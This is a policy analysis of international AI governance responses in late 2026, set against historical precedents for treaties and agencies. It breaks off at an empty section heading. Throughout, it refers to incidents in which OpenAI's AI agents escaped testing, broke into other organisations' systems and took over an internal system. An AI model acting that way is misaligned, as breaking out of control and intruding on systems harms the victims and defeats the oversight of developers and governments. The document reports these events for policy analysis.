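Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said governments could not leave protecting the public to technology companies. Britain would put AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The G20 includes the United States and China, so it is a plausible place to negotiate, but it has no permanent staff and could not respond to an incident itself.

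China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. He accused major powers of seeking "digital hegemony" through AI and wanted the technology to be a shared asset for humanity, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China also wanted technology companies to accept public oversight. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN.

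Of the four permanent members whose positions are described here, China came closest to asking for the missing forum, since a state needs emergency response after a loss-of-control incident. But China risks little by being "not opposed" to oversight while the United States is certain to block it. Willingness to let foreign inspectors into its own AI laboratories would be a better test, but Fu's reported remarks did not address this.

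Yoshua Bengio, the co-chair of the UN Scientific Panel, was one of four outside speakers who also made requests. He told the Council that AI agents had taken actions that would be crimes if a person had committed them (Bengio, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Xinhua reported that he asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design (*UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Stanciuc reported that he also wanted governments to license the most advanced AI as they license nuclear power (*Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*, 2026).

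National regulators license nuclear power stations, while the IAEA publishes safety standards and sends advisers when a country invites them. Even the nuclear comparison is therefore not really a case for an AI equivalent of the IAEA. Governments could introduce Bengio's licences one country at a time, starting with the United States.

Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people could align and monitor them and keep them safe. He asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and for fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents. He also wanted secure channels for governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts to share information about emerging threats.

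Neither Xinhua's fairly detailed summary of Altman's requests nor the excerpts from his speech in Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) include a call for an agency. Altman did say in the speech that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Seven months earlier, he had told the Delhi summit that something like the IAEA might be necessary.

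Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more than Altman did. He proposed narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for misuse and loss-of-control risks, a notification system for incidents that matter to global security, and systems for states to assess advanced AI and verify one another's commitments. Much of the IAEA's work is verifying states' commitments, but Amodei's proposal, as reported, does not specify who would do the verifying or whether they could enter a laboratory.

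Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked for stronger global standards on monitoring and disclosing incidents. He suggested that companies should have to share agents' full traces, which record each step an agent took. Such traces would have saved his staff a lot of work after the July breach. He also warned that science-fiction imagery was making people more afraid and should not drive decisions about the technology.

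### What the United States refused, and why

In the General Assembly, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day, Kratsios told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted by the Center on International Cooperation). The United States opposed a global regulator and wanted each government to develop its own expertise and institutions, with international cooperation focused on sharing best practices. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

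American officials had already given most of their reasons before the breach. In Delhi, Kratsios said AI could not lead to a brighter future if it was subject to "bureaucracies and centralised control". On 25 June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said governments should see AI mainly as an opportunity rather than as something to restrict (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). He instead proposed "innovation sovereignty", meaning a country's ability to contribute to future breakthroughs through partnerships among free-market economies.

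American officials also had a reason to refuse that they did not need to state. An inspection agency would spend much of its time in American laboratories, with access to commercial secrets that China wants. A government that believes it is ahead in AI has a lot to lose from such inspections and may expect to learn little in return.

The argument for national institutions has some force, because an American court can order OpenAI to hand over records if it refuses, while an international agency would have to ask the American government for help. But national institutions offer Australia very little, because Australian regulators cannot inspect a laboratory in California however much expertise they develop. The argument would also be more convincing if American rules were strong, but in September Trump hosted technology executives who agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety, according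 to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

The objection to centralised control is weaker against the more modest proposals, because an office that collects incident reports and warns other countries does not control anybody. The Trump administration may partly accept this, since it reached a narrow deal with China on AI incidents around the same time. Kratsios warned the Council about where dialogue might lead, but he did not reject dialogue itself. The incidents therefore do not seem to have changed the American position on an agency, though they may have made the government more willing to exchange information.

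### Guterres's request in November

In his last address to the General Assembly as Secretary-General, on 22 September, Guterres urged world leaders to regulate AI, according to Slodkowski (2026), in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*. He made his most specific request on 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, where he asked UN members to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk management "within the next year", with independent and credible oversight. He suggested they start by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight.

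He repeated the request the next day at a Security Council meeting on resolving conflicts in a time of rapid technological change. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wanted countries to agree on common baselines for the most advanced AI and common methods for evaluating and verifying its risks. He also said that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because governments held their makers to account.

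"Independent oversight" could mean an agency with inspectors, private auditors or a larger role for the UN Scientific Panel. Guterres had been more specific in 2023, when he named the IAEA as a model. The vagueness was probably deliberate, because a framework gives the United States less to reject. The deadline falls well after his term ends in December 2026, and UN members had not chosen his successor when he set it. He said he would advise the next Secretary-General that people had to control AI properly if humanity was to stay in charge of its world.

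### What each proposal asked for

The table sorts ten prominent proposals from September to November 2026 by what they would require. A dash means the proposal, as reported, did not include the item. The table leaves out the United States because it opposed new international controls, and Britain because it did not propose any in detail.

| Who | Shared standards | Incident reporting | Independent evaluation | Agency with inspection rights | Ban |
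|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Baki | – | – | – | Unclear | – |
| Finnish–Norwegian call | Yes | Yes | Yes | To be explored, without explicit inspection rights | – |
| France | Unspecified framework | – | – | – | – |
| China | Unspecified regulation | – | – | – | – |
| Bengio | – | Yes | Through licensing | – | – |
| Altman | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Amodei | Yes | Yes | Yes | Verification, by an unspecified body | On using AI to develop biological weapons |
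| Delangue | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Guterres | Yes | – | Yes | Oversight, by an unspecified body | – |
| Future of Life Institute | – | – | Through licensing | – | On the most dangerous capabilities |

None of the ten proposals clearly includes an agency with the right to inspect laboratories. The Finnish–Norwegian proposal comes closest, and those by Amodei and Guterres could lead to one if states decided that verification and oversight needed a permanent staff. Five of the ten include incident reporting, and five include shared standards.

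The strictest demands came from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) called for developers to need licences both to build AI systems and to release them, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to AI that improves itself. Companies that could not meet basic safety requirements would lose access to a country's market. These demands are addressed to individual countries and do not need an international agency. People who are very worried about AI do not necessarily want an AI equivalent of the IAEA, perhaps because they think negotiating one would take too long.

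These ten are not a complete count. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's main debate, and some of those speakers may have wanted an agency. Altman and Guterres, the two best-known supporters of the idea in 2023, both asked for something weaker or less definite after an actual loss of control than they had before.

### What polls and forecasts can add

Most American voters supported an international AI agency well before the incidents. In February 2024 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed about 3,600 registered voters on whether the United States should work to create an international agency that would set standards for large AI projects and have the authority to monitor and inspect them. Roughly three quarters were in favour, including large majorities of both Republicans and Democrats. The respondents read arguments for and against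 the proposal first, so their answers were probably more considered than quick responses to an unfamiliar question.

A larger survey, by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, covered about 48,000 people in 47 countries around the end of 2024. About 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation, and about three quarters expected international laws to play a part. International law is a much looser idea than an agency with inspectors, so the two surveys' results are not directly comparable.

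Both surveys took place long before the incidents, so they can't show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind. Support was already at three quarters, which left little room for it to rise. Answering a survey also has no consequences for the respondent. The same American voters might be less keen if they were asked about Chinese inspectors in California, or American AI companies falling behind while they waited for approval.

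American voters' support did not produce an international AI agency or lead their government to ask for one, which is a reason to discount polls when forecasting. AFP's reporters judged in November that international regulation of AI was "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China competed for breakthroughs, but they gave no probability, date or definition of regulation. A useful forecast would specify the agency's inspection rights, because governments could easily create a body called an international AI agency without giving it access to any laboratory.

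### Why the calls came when they did

World leaders gather in New York every September and try to have something to announce, which explains some of the burst of activity. The Security Council had also debated AI during the same week in 2025. United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’* describes speakers at that debate who called AI a "double-edged sword" and warned of an existential threat. There would have been many speeches about AI in September 2026 even without the incidents, but the annual gathering cannot explain why the Council turned to loss of control in particular, or why Guterres was still pressing for a framework in late November.

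Fear of the technology is also older than the incidents. OpenAI and Guterres both mentioned the IAEA within months of GPT-4's release, before any AI agent had broken into anything. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that nearly two thirds of 2,000 American adults surveyed thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or at all. Fear seems to have grown in the weeks before the General Assembly, as employees of large AI developers resigned over the dangers and Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk called for a slowdown. It probably explains A-Baki's comparison and the demands for a halt, though it explains mundane requests, such as the one for a common definition of an incident, less well.

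Companies' interests may have shaped what their leaders asked for. When OpenAI proposed an inspection agency in 2023, it was a distant prospect. By September 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI would have been the obvious first company to inspect. Shared standards would suit a large developer much better, because they would also bind its competitors and might save it from meeting different rules in every country. Delangue's support for open-source AI also fits his company's business of hosting open models.

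Still, this evidence is circumstantial. Altman may have dropped a proposal because his government had publicly rejected it, and Amodei asked for verification even though Anthropic would be subject to it. Company interests also cannot explain why Finland and Norway, neither of which has a leading AI developer, went further towards an agency than any of the executives did.

The lack of a forum for loss of control fits the content of the new proposals better than the other explanations do. It cannot explain their timing by itself, because governments had no such forum in 2023 either. OpenAI's 2023 proposal was about inspecting and restricting very powerful systems. In September 2026, all four outside speakers at the Security Council asked for better ways to report or disclose incidents, and Altman also asked for secure channels for passing on warnings. Hugging Face, UNCTAD and Australia had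 lacked these that summer.

The most plausible account is that the incidents drew attention to a long-standing lack of prompt reports, common definitions and someone to call, and that people mostly asked for those things. An IAEA-style agency would be a much larger undertaking, intended mainly to check on developers before anything went wrong. If governments set up a good reporting system, calls for an agency based on the missing forum should become less frequent, while those based on fear of superintelligence should continue.

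## What governments agreed between September and December 2026

By early December 2026, governments had not finished building any new system for reporting AI incidents, but some had agreed to start. On 25 September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris. These are the two texts in which governments took on commitments of their own. The Finnish–Norwegian call of September and the Bridgetown Call to Action of 23 November mainly call on others to act. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the Finnish–Norwegian call, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). None of the four texts is a treaty or creates an agency.

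### The US–China incident channel

Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Instead, each government published its own list of results. AI is seventh of the eight items on China's list (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*, 2026).

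The two governments promised to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. Both promises are political, so neither government has to ratify anything or would face a penalty for failing to open the channel.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) contains the American text, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and Chinese texts, which are nearly identical. In the American text, the countries "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by" November, while in the Chinese text they agreed to establish it and would hold the exchange "in" November. Both texts contain only an agreement to establish the channel, so the two countries decided on 25 September to create it and left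 its opening for later.

The other difference is that the American text refers to "super intelligence" where the Chinese text refers to AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the American term. If the term covered only machines far more capable than people, the channel would not cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face. Probably no one intended that, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.

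The idea predates the summit. Trump and Xi agreed to start an AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Officials held a first exchange during trade talks shortly before Xi's visit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At those New York meetings, they discussed early warnings of potential threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

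### What the two governments left undefined

Neither government's summary defines an incident, names an office to receive alerts or sets a deadline. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a gala in New York that the channel was for rapid warnings about serious incidents (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). He did not say what counted as serious. A week later there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what either side should do after receiving an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

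Whether the summer's events would have required Washington to warn Beijing depends on how a rule defines an incident. A strict rule might have required a warning on 5 July, when OpenAI found that its agents had taken over an internal system. A rule limited to incidents affecting the other country might never have required one, because no Chinese system is publicly known to have been hit.

The two militaries agreed at the same summit to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so it is unclear which line officials would use if they could not tell an accident from an attack. If an American AI agent were causing a Chinese power company's network to fail, for example, either line could be appropriate.

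The governments have described the dialogue's purpose differently. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders wanted to use it to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)). Those terms describe harm that people cause on purpose. Bessent expected the American side to raise pre-release checks on advanced systems and human authority over consequential decisions. These subjects are closer to loss of control, but China's public summary does not list them.

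*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the Chinese state-media commentary account Yuyuan Tantian, set out the most detailed agenda. It proposed that the November talks settle what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. The two sides would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one of them failed to report. People involved on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian that there had been too little time in September for such specifics. The article is commentary and doesn't commit the Chinese government, but it covers nearly everything the summit left out. A penalty for not reporting would be the hardest part to negotiate, since each government would have to let the other judge its conduct.

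It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the United States had begun a new round of dialogue with China and that the two countries were setting up the channel (Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026)). He may have meant the preparations, because the governments had not announced a date a week later. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as due that month.

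Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If China's understanding is the same, this goes further than the Lima statement of 2024, in which Xi and President Biden affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it concerns armed forces' deliberate use of AI, and would not help anyone deal with an agent that had escaped from a company's test.

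### The Paris Declaration

President Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed it on 9 November, and the Dutch government published the text the next day. The companies involved were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

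The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. Australia did not sign either, although its prime minister had signed the Finnish–Norwegian call in September. Support has since grown, and on 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

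The signatories name loss of control as one of the risks they want to manage. They commit to a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and to publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Governments also commit to giving whistleblowers secure and confidential ways to raise concerns. The declaration contains no deadlines or penalties, and no procedure for complaining about a signatory that does nothing.

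Developers promised to build in ways of shutting down a model's operations, "including during training and internal use". This is probably the most useful commitment for preventing another Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI's agents got out at that stage, which the EU AI Act largely leaves out. The promise covers only operations within the developer's control, so it would not apply to an agent that had copied itself onto somebody else's computers.

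The declaration's wording on incidents is softer. The signatories call rapid alert systems essential and commit in general terms to information sharing, reporting and early warning. They also "recognize the value" of using the same incident classifications and of sharing timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents". These incidents include warning signs of serious harm, so a near miss could qualify. But the declaration does not specify who must tell whom, or when. If a government learned of an escaped agent and told nobody, it would be acting against the spirit of the declaration, but it would be hard to show that it had broken a specific commitment.

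The signatories are even more cautious about institutions. They see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". Finland and Norway, which had asked UN members in September to explore creating an international institution, accepted this weaker wording seven weeks later. They may have done so to get companies and other governments to sign, and they have not withdrawn the earlier call. Still, the declaration gives existing bodies more to do rather than moving towards an IAEA-style agency. The network of national AI institutes, in particular, would help make evaluation results comparable between countries.

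In the declaration, governments recognise that their laws need to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including where harm crosses borders. If they changed their laws accordingly, victims abroad, such as a foreign hospital, could have a clearer claim against a developer. Macron wants to go further and make market access conditional on agreeing to the declaration's principles. That would put pressure on companies that stayed away, but the signatories did not commit to it in Paris.

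### The Bridgetown Call to Action

The UN and Barbados hosted a one-day summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. The organisers expected about 150 participants, including a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts, and excluded military uses of AI from the discussion. They did not plan to negotiate an outcome, so American and Chinese attendance does not mean that either government endorsed the result.

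The Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the AI capacity of developing countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed regional pools of processors to give every country a basic level of computing power, and stronger institutions for responding to AI risks. At the same event, António Guterres asked UN members to begin talks on a risk management framework. None of these measures is binding or triggered by an incident.

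Even the proposed framework would be modest. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said beforehand that countries could use it to build their own safety systems, but that it was "not a treaty" and "not regulation".

Money for national systems matters to incident response because a warning is useless to a country with nobody to act on it. Gill cited a World Bank figure of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and only six in low-income ones. Even Australia was slow to get OpenAI's email to the right people, and a country without a response team might never have understood it.

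Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said yes when an interviewer asked whether an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and whether the government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. Compensation would have helped the victims of 2026 more than a kill switch. OpenAI's agents did not reach the Australian portal through a product that Australia had bought, so cutting off Australian customers would not have kept the agents out.

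### What the texts would do after an incident

The table compares the three texts using the six things a state might want from an international body.

| Function | US–China channel and dialogue | Paris Declaration | Bridgetown Call to Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Between the two governments, once the channel opens | Encouraged, without a procedure | No |
| Facts | No | Independent testing of models, but no incident investigations | No |
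| Attribution | Only what the other government chooses to admit | No | No |
| Assistance | None promised | Alerts meant to limit the damage | Investment in advance, no emergency help |
| Collective measures | No | No | No |
| New rules | Talks | A common evaluation framework, still to be written | No, though Guterres asked for talks |

Governments made the most progress on notification, which is also what speakers at the Security Council had mostly asked for in September. Nobody gained a right to examine a developer's records after an incident. The Paris signatories support independent evaluation, but testing an agent before release would not show what it later did in a victim's network.

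The United States preferred a domestic alternative, the voluntary code that technology executives had accepted in September. Such a code might make incidents rarer, but a foreign government cannot use it to demand information. In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global regulation, while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

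### Can a channel between two states replace a forum?

The best argument for a small arrangement is that the United States and China might use it. Most of the leading developers are in these two countries, so their governments could cover most of the places where a serious loss of control is likely to begin, and they don't need the consent of nearly 200 others. A Chinese scholar quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework between the two countries "unrealistic" and recommends narrow steps such as joint exercises, agreed terminology and communication about incidents. The US government also accepts this channel but has rejected nearly everything more ambitious.

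A channel also addresses what may be the most dangerous kind of incident, an accident that another government mistakes for a deliberate act. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that governments could easily misread an AI-enabled cyber incident as deliberate escalation. If an American company's AI agent entered a Chinese military network, a message within the hour explaining that it was an accident could be more useful than a UN report six months later. The players in RAND's exercises wanted such a link to Beijing for the same reason.

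But China would have to believe the message. A government that had launched a real attack would also call it an accident, and the channel as announced includes no way to verify the claim. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche points to Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as a model. According to EconoTimes, he argues that the United States and China still lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a shared understanding of how to respond. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting by sharing non-sensitive technical information. This seems sensible, because each government may be reluctant to tell its main rival that it has lost control of a valuable system.

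Before a government can pass on information about an incident, it also has to learn of it from the developer or from its own agencies. The September agreement does not oblige companies to tell their own governments about incidents, and OpenAI itself took weeks to find the intrusion in Australia.

Two-state channels are also fragile, because they stop when either state leaves. American and Chinese officials held an AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not survive the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. A larger body can continue after losing a member, as WHO did for its remaining members when the United States left.

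The most serious objection is that the channel leaves out other countries. None of the known victims of OpenAI's agents in 2026 would have received a warning through it, because none of them was Chinese. Mottley complained in Bridgetown that small states often have no say in rules that affect them, and here they would also have no access to the warnings. An agent spreading from California could reach a bank in Barbados while American and Chinese officials discussed it on a line that Barbados could not join.

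The channel therefore cannot replace a forum, although it could do one of a forum's jobs for the two governments most likely to frighten each other. It would be much more useful to other countries if both governments promised to pass on warnings to any country whose systems were at risk, as the nuclear notification rules adopted after the Chernobyl accident require for radiation. They could use the UN's cyber contact directory for this and would not need a new agency.

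## Whether earlier crises produced international agencies

People who expect an AI agency often reason from the IAEA, which was created after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities and no international body was responsible for such weapons. Goldschmidt (1977), in *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, counts more than ten years between the first proposals for international control and the agency's statute. Most later crises did not produce a new agency. More often, existing bodies gained new duties or powers, sometimes within months.

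### From Hiroshima to the IAEA

The UN reacted quickly to the atomic bomb. In January 1946, less than six months after Hiroshima, the General Assembly's first resolution created an Atomic Energy Commission, which was a forum for negotiation with no powers of its own.

In June 1946, according to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented the commission with a plan for an agency that would own or manage every nuclear activity capable of endangering world security. The agency could punish violators, and no great power could veto its decisions. The United States would give up its bombs once the system worked. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban nuclear weapons first, destroy them within three months, and only then discuss controls.

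Baruch forced a vote on his plan on 30 December 1946. Ten members supported it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a participant's account published by the IAEA. The first Soviet reactor had started up four days earlier, and Stalin was already racing to build a bomb so that the Americans would not have the only ones. The US Congress was also moving away from international control. That summer it had passed the McMahon Act, which barred sharing information on industrial uses of nuclear energy with other countries until effective safeguards existed. The UN commission held about 200 sessions without achieving anything.

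By 1953 secrecy had also failed, since the Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain in 1952. On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech, an agency that would collect nuclear material from national stockpiles and distribute it for peaceful uses. He stressed that this could begin before countries agreed on a complete system of worldwide inspection, the issue over which Baruch's plan had failed.

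The Soviet Union at first dismissed the proposal for an International Atomic Energy Agency. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected that the plan would spread bomb-grade material around the world, and American officials had no good answer. In May 1954 the United States said it would create the agency with or without the Soviet Union, which joined the negotiations in July 1955. Eighty-one countries unanimously approved the agency's statute in October 1956, and it took effect in July 1957.

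Each of the great powers gained something from the agency and gave up little. The United States had lost its monopoly, and its companies feared losing reactor sales to Britain and Canada. The agency let the United States attach conditions to a technology that was spreading anyway. The Soviet Union gained a lasting seat on the governing board and a chance to compete for influence in developing countries. The most serious disputes over safeguards would go to the Security Council, where it had a veto. The Soviet Union pledged only 50 kilograms of uranium-235, against 5,000 from the United States. Britain and France also got lasting board seats, and neither had to stop its weapons programme.

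A state that joined the IAEA only had to pay its share of the budget. It did not have to accept inspections unless it requested them or received the agency's help. The government in Beijing gained nothing from the agency, because the United States kept it out and Taiwan held the Chinese seat until 1971.

No accident prompted the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The two worst nuclear accidents of the decade, an explosion at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union and a fire at Windscale in Britain, both happened in the autumn of 1957, after the agency's statute had taken effect. Fear of nuclear war motivated Eisenhower, but that fear was also present when Baruch made his earlier proposal. By 1955, however, Stalin was dead, the American nuclear monopoly was over, and the new proposal required much less.

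The agency was also much weaker than its founders had hoped. Fischer recalls in *Looking back* that Eisenhower had four main tasks in mind for it, chiefly reversing the arms race, and that by 1957 none looked achievable soon. The United States mostly bypassed the agency, and by the end of 1959 it had signed its own nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries.

A nuclear accident did lead to a different UN body in those years. In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. India called for an end to all nuclear explosions. Fischer writes that the United States tried to deflect this call by proposing a UN committee to study radiation's effects on health. The committee, which still exists, is much more like the UN Scientific Panel on AI than the IAEA, since it assesses evidence and has no power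 over anyone.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Nobody was physically injured. The IAEA's director general, Sigvard Eklund, recommended two treaties, one requiring states to report nuclear accidents promptly and one on states helping each other afterwards. The agency's board turned both down because it thought clear guidelines would be enough.

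On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl exploded, and the outside world did not find out for two days. On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) agreed to draft two treaties it had previously refused. Experts from 62 countries wrote them between 21 July and 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members adopted both on 26 September. The notification treaty took effect a month later and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

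The notification treaty applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could endanger another country. The state responsible must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident and send updates as the situation develops. States may choose whether to report accidents outside the treaty's list, such as those involving nuclear weapons.

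The assistance treaty is looser, since a state that receives a request for help decides whether it can give any and on what terms, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*. Neither treaty covers the safe operation of reactors or the prevention of accidents, according to *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO. Governments had agreed to notify one another of an accident like Chernobyl, but had not agreed to inspections of their reactors to prevent one. A separate safety treaty followed in 1994, which relies on countries reviewing one another's reports.

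The speed had several causes. The IAEA already had a meeting place, lawyers and technical staff, and it had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects after Three Mile Island. The fallout had reached much of Europe, so few governments could treat it as another country's problem. The Soviet Union also cooperated, even though it had the most reason to be embarrassed.

The AI incidents of 2026 look much more like Three Mile Island than like Chernobyl. They frightened specialists but hurt nobody, and governments responded with texts that encourage information sharing without setting a binding procedure. If the nuclear pattern held, governments could quickly turn those texts into a treaty after a much more harmful incident, but the drafters would first have to find a body to run it.

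### Disease outbreaks

International health institutions began as a response to cholera. After two epidemics had crossed Europe, twelve governments met in Paris in 1851 to agree on quarantine rules. They disagreed about how the disease spread and about the cost to shipping. Cholera killed enormous numbers of people during these early negotiations, but no convention took effect until a modest one in 1892 for traffic through the Suez Canal. Governments set up a permanent health office in Paris in 1907 and WHO in 1948.

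WHO had existed for more than fifty years when SARS, a severe respiratory disease, spread from southern China in 2002 and 2003, killing nearly 800 people. China was slow to report it, and WHO's 1969 rules required countries to report only a few other diseases. In May 2003, during the outbreak, WHO's members passed a resolution confirming that WHO could use unofficial sources to check outbreaks, according to its *Key step forward on International Health Rules* (2003).

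WHO member states adopted the revised International Health Regulations on 23 May 2005, two years after the SARS outbreak. SARS seems to have sped up and strengthened a draft that officials had already been working on for eight years. A New Zealand minister's statement published by Scoop (2005) says that the new rules had been under development since 1995 and that SARS led to further revisions. CIDRAP's *WHO updates rules to prevent spread of disease* (2005) also mentions avian influenza as a factor.

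COVID-19 killed thousands of times as many people as SARS, but the reforms that followed it were slower and more divisive. The amendments to the International Health Regulations, which the United States rejected, took more than four years, and the Pandemic Agreement, still not in force, took more than five. The scale of a disaster therefore does not reliably predict the scale of reform. SARS was frightening but ended within months, so governments did not spend years blaming one another, as they did over COVID-19.

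### Chemical and biological weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is the best example of a new agency with its own inspectors, and it took most of a century to create. Germany used chlorine on a large scale at Ypres in 1915. In 1925 governments banned the use of chemical weapons in war, but they did not ban possession or provide inspectors. Negotiators in Geneva began serious work on a complete ban in 1980. UN experts confirmed in 1984 that chemical weapons had been used against Iran, and in 1988 Iraq killed thousands of Kurds with gas at Halabja.

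These attacks made the negotiations more urgent but did not settle the argument over inspections. The breakthrough came as the Cold War ended. In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy most of their stocks, and in 1991 President George H. W. Bush dropped the American demand to keep a small reserve. The chemical industry, whose plants would be inspected, had helped design the rules. Negotiators finished the treaty in 1992, and the OPCW opened in 1997. Any member may demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but none did so in the treaty's first twenty-five years.

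The clearest failure to create an agency involved biological weapons. In the early 1990s Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had run a huge secret programme in breach of the BWC. In response, the treaty's members set up a group in 1994 to draft a verification protocol. By spring 2001 the chairman had produced a nearly complete text, with compulsory declarations, visits to laboratories, investigations and a new organisation to carry them out.

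On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and trade secrets. The anthrax letters followed within three months, when the convention still had no inspectorate and the treaty to create one was almost finished. At the review conference that December, the American delegation proposed ending the mandate of the group negotiating the protocol, and the meeting was suspended for a year. When it resumed, members agreed only to hold annual discussions. In 2006 they created a secretariat, which started with three people.

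The letters probably confirmed the American government's view, since a treaty between states seemed unlikely to stop a lone attacker. Yet the FBI eventually traced the spores to an American army laboratory, the kind of place the protocol's visits would have covered. Congress had meanwhile tightened domestic rules on who could hold dangerous pathogens, and biodefence spending rose by billions of dollars.

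### The centre in Tallinn

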